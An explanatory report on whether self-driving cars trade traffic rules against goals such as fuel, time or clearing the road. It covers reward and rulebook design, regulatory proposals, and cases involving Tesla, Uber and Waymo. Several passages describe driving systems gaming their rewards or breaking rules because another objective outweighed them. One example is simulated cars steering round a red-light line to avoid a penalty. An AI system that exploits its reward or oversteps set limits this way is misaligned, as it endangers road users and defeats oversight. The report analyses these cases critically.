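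The policy lost reward points whenever its planned path broke one of three rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. Near an obstacle, the software cut the penalties for leaving the lane or the road to a tenth of their usual size but left the collision penalty unchanged. The policy earned 60 points for getting past the obstacle and back into its lane, but only 10 if it reached the end of the stretch in the wrong place. It lost points for driving slower than 10 km/h or faster than 50 km/h.

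Bogdoll and colleagues call this a rulebook, but the reward is a weighted sum, not a strict order. If the car's planned paths cross the line over 20 m of driving, and the lane rule is not scaled further, the penalty is 20 points normally and 2 under the exception. The 60-point bonus outweighs both, so crossing the line earns more reward even without the exception.

The results fit this. Policies that controlled acceleration and steering directly mostly failed, and the reduced penalties made no clear difference. The DreamerV3 learning algorithm did much better when it chose whole paths instead. Adding the reduced penalties improved it further, but it still sometimes failed. In most of the failures, the car returned to its own lane too early.

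This is decent evidence that a policy can learn when to cross a line and when to go back, but weaker evidence that it can recognise an exception for itself. The simulator supplied the positions of the obstacles and the signal to reduce the penalties, whereas a car on a real road would have to work these out from its sensors. The exception was also broader than the German one, since it reduced the penalty for leaving the road as well as for crossing the line. The reward had no term for fuel, so the study doesn't test whether a policy would use an exception to save fuel.

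### Ranks or weights?

The main objection to a strict order is that it ignores how much is at stake. The smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any improvement on a lower one. Suppose a car could pass the lorry now with a one in a billion risk of a collision, or wait an hour for traffic to thin and reduce the risk to 0.9 in a billion. If collision risk ranks first, the car waits. At the prices used earlier, $1 million for a collision and $20 for an hour of a passenger's time, the wait costs $20 and the reduction in risk is worth a hundredth of a cent.

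One experiment by Censi and colleagues has a more troubling result. Their planner was driving at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in its own lane and one in the oncoming lane, both moving slowly towards it, and it could not avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and it hit at a lower speed. When collisions that were its own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. Under that ranking, avoiding fault takes priority over any reduction in the force of the crash.

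A designer might let the planner ignore small differences in risk, but this can make its choices inconsistent. Suppose the planner treats two risks as equal if they differ by less than 0.5 in a billion. Path A has a risk of 1.0 in a billion and uses 300 ml of fuel, path B has a risk of 1.4 and uses 200 ml, and path C has a risk of 1.8 and uses 100 ml. A and B tie on risk, so B wins on fuel, and C beats B in the same way. But A beats C on risk, so every path loses to another one. A fixed limit avoids this, for example by scoring any risk below 2 in a billion as zero. All three paths then tie on risk, and the car takes C, the riskiest, because it uses the least fuel. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to accept any risk below it, because the car will take that risk to save fuel.

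Strict ordering can also cause computational problems. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares a new method for planning under ranked rules to the usual one, which solves one level at a time. The two tied in 117 of 150 driving scenarios. In two others, the level-by-level planner got stuck on a poor solution to its lane rule, left the road and stopped, and the lower levels couldn't undo the mistake. This is a fault in the solver rather than in ranking itself, but a real car has to use some solver.

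Weighting the rules takes the size of each violation into account, but it brings back the kind of trade-off in which a car runs a red light because saving a minute of waiting is worth more than the 10-cent fine.

In a rulebook, a designer can give several rules the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum, so that the car trades them against each other but not against higher-ranked rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen ranked groups. The company's own software had about 15 rules. Fuel, comfort and journey time could share the bottom group, where their weights would affect how the car drives but could not make it run a red light.

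For the fuel-saving car, ranking the rules seems clearly better than using a single weighted sum. Weights make the most sense when two serious risks conflict, and a few millilitres of fuel is not a serious consideration. Researchers are still working on combining ranked rules with temporal logic, for instance in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

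### Who should set the order?

Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They would leave the remaining choices to manufacturers. Aptiv similarly suggests in *Structured AI and Rulebooks* that its ranked rules could guide officials who write regulations, though the company has an interest in regulators adopting its format.

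Reed and colleagues also want governments to decide, but through an *ethical goal function* that would score how good or bad a car's behaviour is, based on factors such as collision risk, the weather and other road users. The car would choose the action with the highest score, even if that meant exceeding the speed limit or mounting the kerb. An international body would design the framework, and each country would set its own values after public consultation and revise them with experience. Cars would switch functions at the border. Manufacturers could still make a car feel comfortable or sporty within those limits, but owners could not change the function. Reed and colleagues reject an earlier proposal for an "ethical knob" that would let passengers put their own safety first.

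Public control would answer one complaint about weights, that an engineer may decide without noticing how much benefit justifies running a red light. But if a government's function includes fuel or emissions, a large enough reduction in either would still justify breaking a rule, unless the function ranks them below the law. Reed and colleagues want safety to come first, but there is little safety reason for a car to wait at a red light when the junction is empty.

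Reed and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of letting cars depart from the rules. Other road users expect a car to stop at a red light, and one that doesn't may be driving without reasonable consideration for them, even if its calculation was sound. This is a reason to limit the goal function to emergencies, but someone would then have to define an emergency in advance. Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe such unusual situations well enough.

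## Have cars on public roads traded rules against other goals?

Cars on public roads have broken traffic rules to serve other goals, but there seems to be no documented case of a car that learned to do so to save fuel. The cases below come mainly from the files of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Neither those files nor the press coverage of the same cases describes a violation committed to save fuel.

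That is only weak evidence that it has never happened. The files cover a handful of companies, and the agencies were looking for safety defects, not energy savings. Tesla's and Waymo's cars are also electric, so they save little by not stopping. The Interstate 24 field test put a controller trained to save energy on a public road, but the controller had few ways to break a rule.

The nearest cases involve other goals:

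| Case | Rule | Competing goal | Origin of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Take care not to hit pedestrians | Avoiding false alarms | Programmed |
| Tesla rolling stops, 2020–2022 | Stop fully at a stop sign | Not stated | Programmed |
| Tesla speeding | Keep to the speed limit | The driver's chosen style, or the flow of traffic | Partly a setting, otherwise unknown |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Stay stopped for a school bus | Not holding up priority vehicles | A designed feature, set off by new predictions |
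| Waymo and a school bus, January 2026 | Stay stopped for a school bus | None known | A remote worker's wrong answer; still under investigation |
| Teslas at red lights, investigation opened in 2025 | Wait for green | None identified | Unknown |

### Exceptions that engineers wrote

In October 2020, Tesla gave the test version of Full Self-Driving a "rolling stop" function, which let the car go through all-way stops without fully stopping. Tesla lists the conditions for it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form that manufacturers fill in themselves. The driver had to enable the function in the profile settings, the car had to be approaching at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to have a clear enough view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.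 If any condition was not met, the car stopped.

Engineers decided in advance when the car could skip a full stop, choosing situations in which a collision was unlikely; the car did not learn this behaviour from a reward. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it agreed to disable rolling stops through a software update to 53,822 cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), but the law required a full stop regardless of the risk.

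In the recall report, Tesla gave no reason for the feature, and Hill (2022) noted that nobody outside the company knew the reason. Saving energy is unlikely, because rolling through at such a low speed saves almost none. Saving time and driving more like a human seem more likely.

A year later, in February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely or disregard some speed limits, according to Fortune (2023). Tesla had already committed to disabling the programmed rolling stop, so these incomplete stops probably had another cause, such as faulty perception, other code or imitation of human drivers.

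Tesla's driving profiles also let the customer choose how assertively the car drives. In October 2025, Tesla added one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others, and NHTSA asked the company about it. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), version 15 monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster profiles. A new feature called "Speed Camera Slowdown" can slow the car when it detects a speed camera, unless the driver presses the accelerator or picks a faster profile. If the driver cancels the slowdown twice at the same camera, the car no longer slows down there.

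The feature suggests that Tesla expects some of its cars to be speeding when they reach a camera, since a car within the limit would have little reason to slow down. It also makes the car's speed depend on enforcement, much as a reward that counted only likely fines would. The instructions for cancelling the slowdown look like ordinary programming, but Tesla does not explain how its cars set their speeds elsewhere. In Europe, where Tesla is seeking approval, it has promised that its cars will not exceed the limit by more than 10%, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, which would be a firm cap set above the legal limit.

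Speeding by Tesla's driverless taxis is harder to explain as the driver's choice. The service had just opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 when NHTSA asked Tesla about videos that appeared to show one car speeding and another using the wrong lane (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos*, 2025). In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that the taxis had sped through active school zones. The evidence consists of three social media videos and, by NHTSA's count, four incidents, with no crashes (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026). NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, and has made no finding about whether the cars were speeding or why.

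An older example of a programmed trade-off comes from the Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash describes a function called "action suppression". When the software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the human operator took over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

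The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay then lasted one second. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was some 23 m from her when the delay began. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at roughly 25 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

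Removing the delay alone might not have achieved this, because Uber had also programmed the car to sound an alarm and slow gently, rather than brake fully, when braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber was relying on the operator, who was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber's engineers, not a learning algorithm, had chosen to give up some protection against real hazards for fewer false alarms.

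### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after a media report of one such case.

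Waymo explained the cause that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles such as school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the extended stop arm to clear the way.

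The features already existed, but they did not cause this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The change made the software more likely to classify a waiting car as an obstruction. The software had apparently always ranked the two goals wrongly for this situation, and a change in another part of the system exposed the error. Waymo fixed it by stopping the software from putting the need to get out of the way above the duty to stay stopped.

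Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. It counted 12 citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November.

This is the clearest case in this report of a driverless car breaking a traffic law because its software gave another goal priority. The explanation comes from Waymo itself, but it is specific, and the company had little to gain by inventing a design error. The case does not show reward hacking, because Waymo says it designed the features and does not mention a reward or describe how it produced the new predictions.

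The violations continued after the update, and at least one seems to have had a different cause. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children on 12 January 2026. The car's software sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but nothing in its account suggests that the car drove on to clear the road for the bus.

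In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying it aims to identify what caused the later incidents, so the agency does not yet accept that Waymo's original explanation covers them.

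Waymo issued another recall in June 2026 over its cars' performance around construction zones. According to the company's chronology, published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo restricted motorway driving while it looked for the root causes, began updating the cars on 16 June and started returning to motorways on 25 June. The restriction limited the danger before Waymo had a full explanation.

### Teslas at red lights

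The investigation closest to the opening thought experiment is NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which began on 7 October 2025. It covers about 2.9 million Teslas and starts from 58 reported incidents, 14 of them crashes or fires, with 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Another 18 complaints and one media report alleged that the car failed to stay stopped on red or stop fully, or that it misread the signal.

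In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. Saving energy is a poor explanation, because a stationary Tesla has already lost its kinetic energy and has no engine to idle. Leaving early saves only the energy that the electronics and heating would use during the wait. It also saves time, but the car may instead have misread the signal.

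Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. A general preference for saving time should cause violations at many junctions, so a cluster at one points more towards something specific to that junction, such as lights that the software had trouble reading. NHTSA has not said that this was the cause.

The other common complaint was that cars moved into opposing lanes, sometimes during a turn and sometimes across a double yellow line. The simulated Tartu cars drove round the end of a red-light line to avoid a penalty, but NHTSA's file contains no evidence that the Teslas were avoiding one. Misread lane markings could also send a car into an opposing lane.

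By 3 December, the number of reports had risen to 80. NHTSA then sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers originally due on 19 January 2026. Tesla asked for more time, partly because its keyword searches had returned many records unrelated to violations. It still had 8,313 search results to check by hand for possible violations, at about 300 a day, according to Asianet Newsable. The latest extension, in NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own tests and its changes to the software.

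No later filing in the case has been found, so as of November 2026 it appears to still be a preliminary evaluation with no published finding on the cause. The case is easy to confuse with a second investigation of FSD, which concerns poor visibility and covers 3.2 million cars. NHTSA has upgraded the second investigation to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

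### Why outsiders can seldom identify the cause

Suppose a video shows a driverless car running a red light at an empty junction. The camera may have misread the light, or a programmer may have written an exception. The driving network may have copied human drivers who do the same, or training may have rewarded it for saving time. The car's path could be identical in all four cases.

Logs from the car can narrow down the cause. If the software classified the light as green, perception failed. If it classified the light as red and still planned to cross, the fault lies in how the system chose its path. But the logs cannot show whether that choice came from a programmed exception, a copied habit or a badly weighted reward, because they record what the car detected and did, not what its training rewarded.

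NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) is meant mainly to get the first kind of answer. For each crash, the agency wants a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation and includes what the car perceived, whether that was accurate, what the car planned to do and what warning it gave the driver. NHTSA also asks for the system's design and Tesla's view of the cause, which could involve training. It does not ask specifically for the reward, its weights or the training data, probably because it is mainly investigating whether an attentive driver gets enough warning to step in, and it can answer that without knowing the reward.

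The public sees less than NHTSA does because companies may ask the agency to keep business information confidential and supply a redacted version for publication. After NHTSA questioned Tesla about its Austin taxis in 2025, the agency recorded that Tesla had requested confidentiality and that no public version of its response was available (Bloomberg Government, *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month*, 2025). Federal crash records are also so heavily redacted that it is unclear how much the public can learn from them (Hill and Parkinson, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

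Overall crash statistics do not show why a particular car ran a red light, and they leave out the times a car ran one without hitting anything. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation to argue that Tesla had promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety figures, and that the agency's own data collection had dangerous gaps. Better crash rates would help show how safe the cars are, but they would have the same two limits.

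Waymo's school-bus report shows that a company can identify a competing goal when it chooses to explain its cars' behavior. Without that explanation, outsiders would have known only that the cars stopped for buses and then drove on. Some might have blamed a reward for quick trips, with no way to check.

### Who answers for a violation?

NHTSA states that the person in the driver's seat of a car using FSD (Supervised) remains fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic law. Similarly, after the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

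In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because state law allowed tickets only for human drivers. California had already passed a law to fix this, Assembly Bill 1777 (2024), but it did not take effect until 1 July 2026. When a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode, an officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours.

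The notice carries no set fine, but the department can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit, which could be a stronger deterrent than a ticket. Austin's school district sent Waymo several $300 tickets, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. At $300 each, the 12 citations in Waymo's recall report would have totaled $3,600, a trivial sum for a company with thousands of cars. Losing a permit would stop the whole fleet. But the threat works only if the department is willing to use that power for violations that hurt nobody, such as running a red light at an empty junction.

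Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in moving responsibility from the driver to a company. Each self-driving car would have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. While the car drove itself, a person in the driving seat would be immune from prosecution for how it drove, but would have to take over if it gave a proper warning. For cars with nobody on board in charge, a licensed operator would have further duties. If a car broke traffic law, the regulator could order the company to fix the problem, require it to make amends or fine it.

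Under the Act, a car counts as travelling "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This is closer to a limit on the rate of violations than to an outright ban. Officials will have to decide what rate is acceptable, and whether to treat random violations differently from those that occur where breaking the rule saves the most time or fuel.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of this system still depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.
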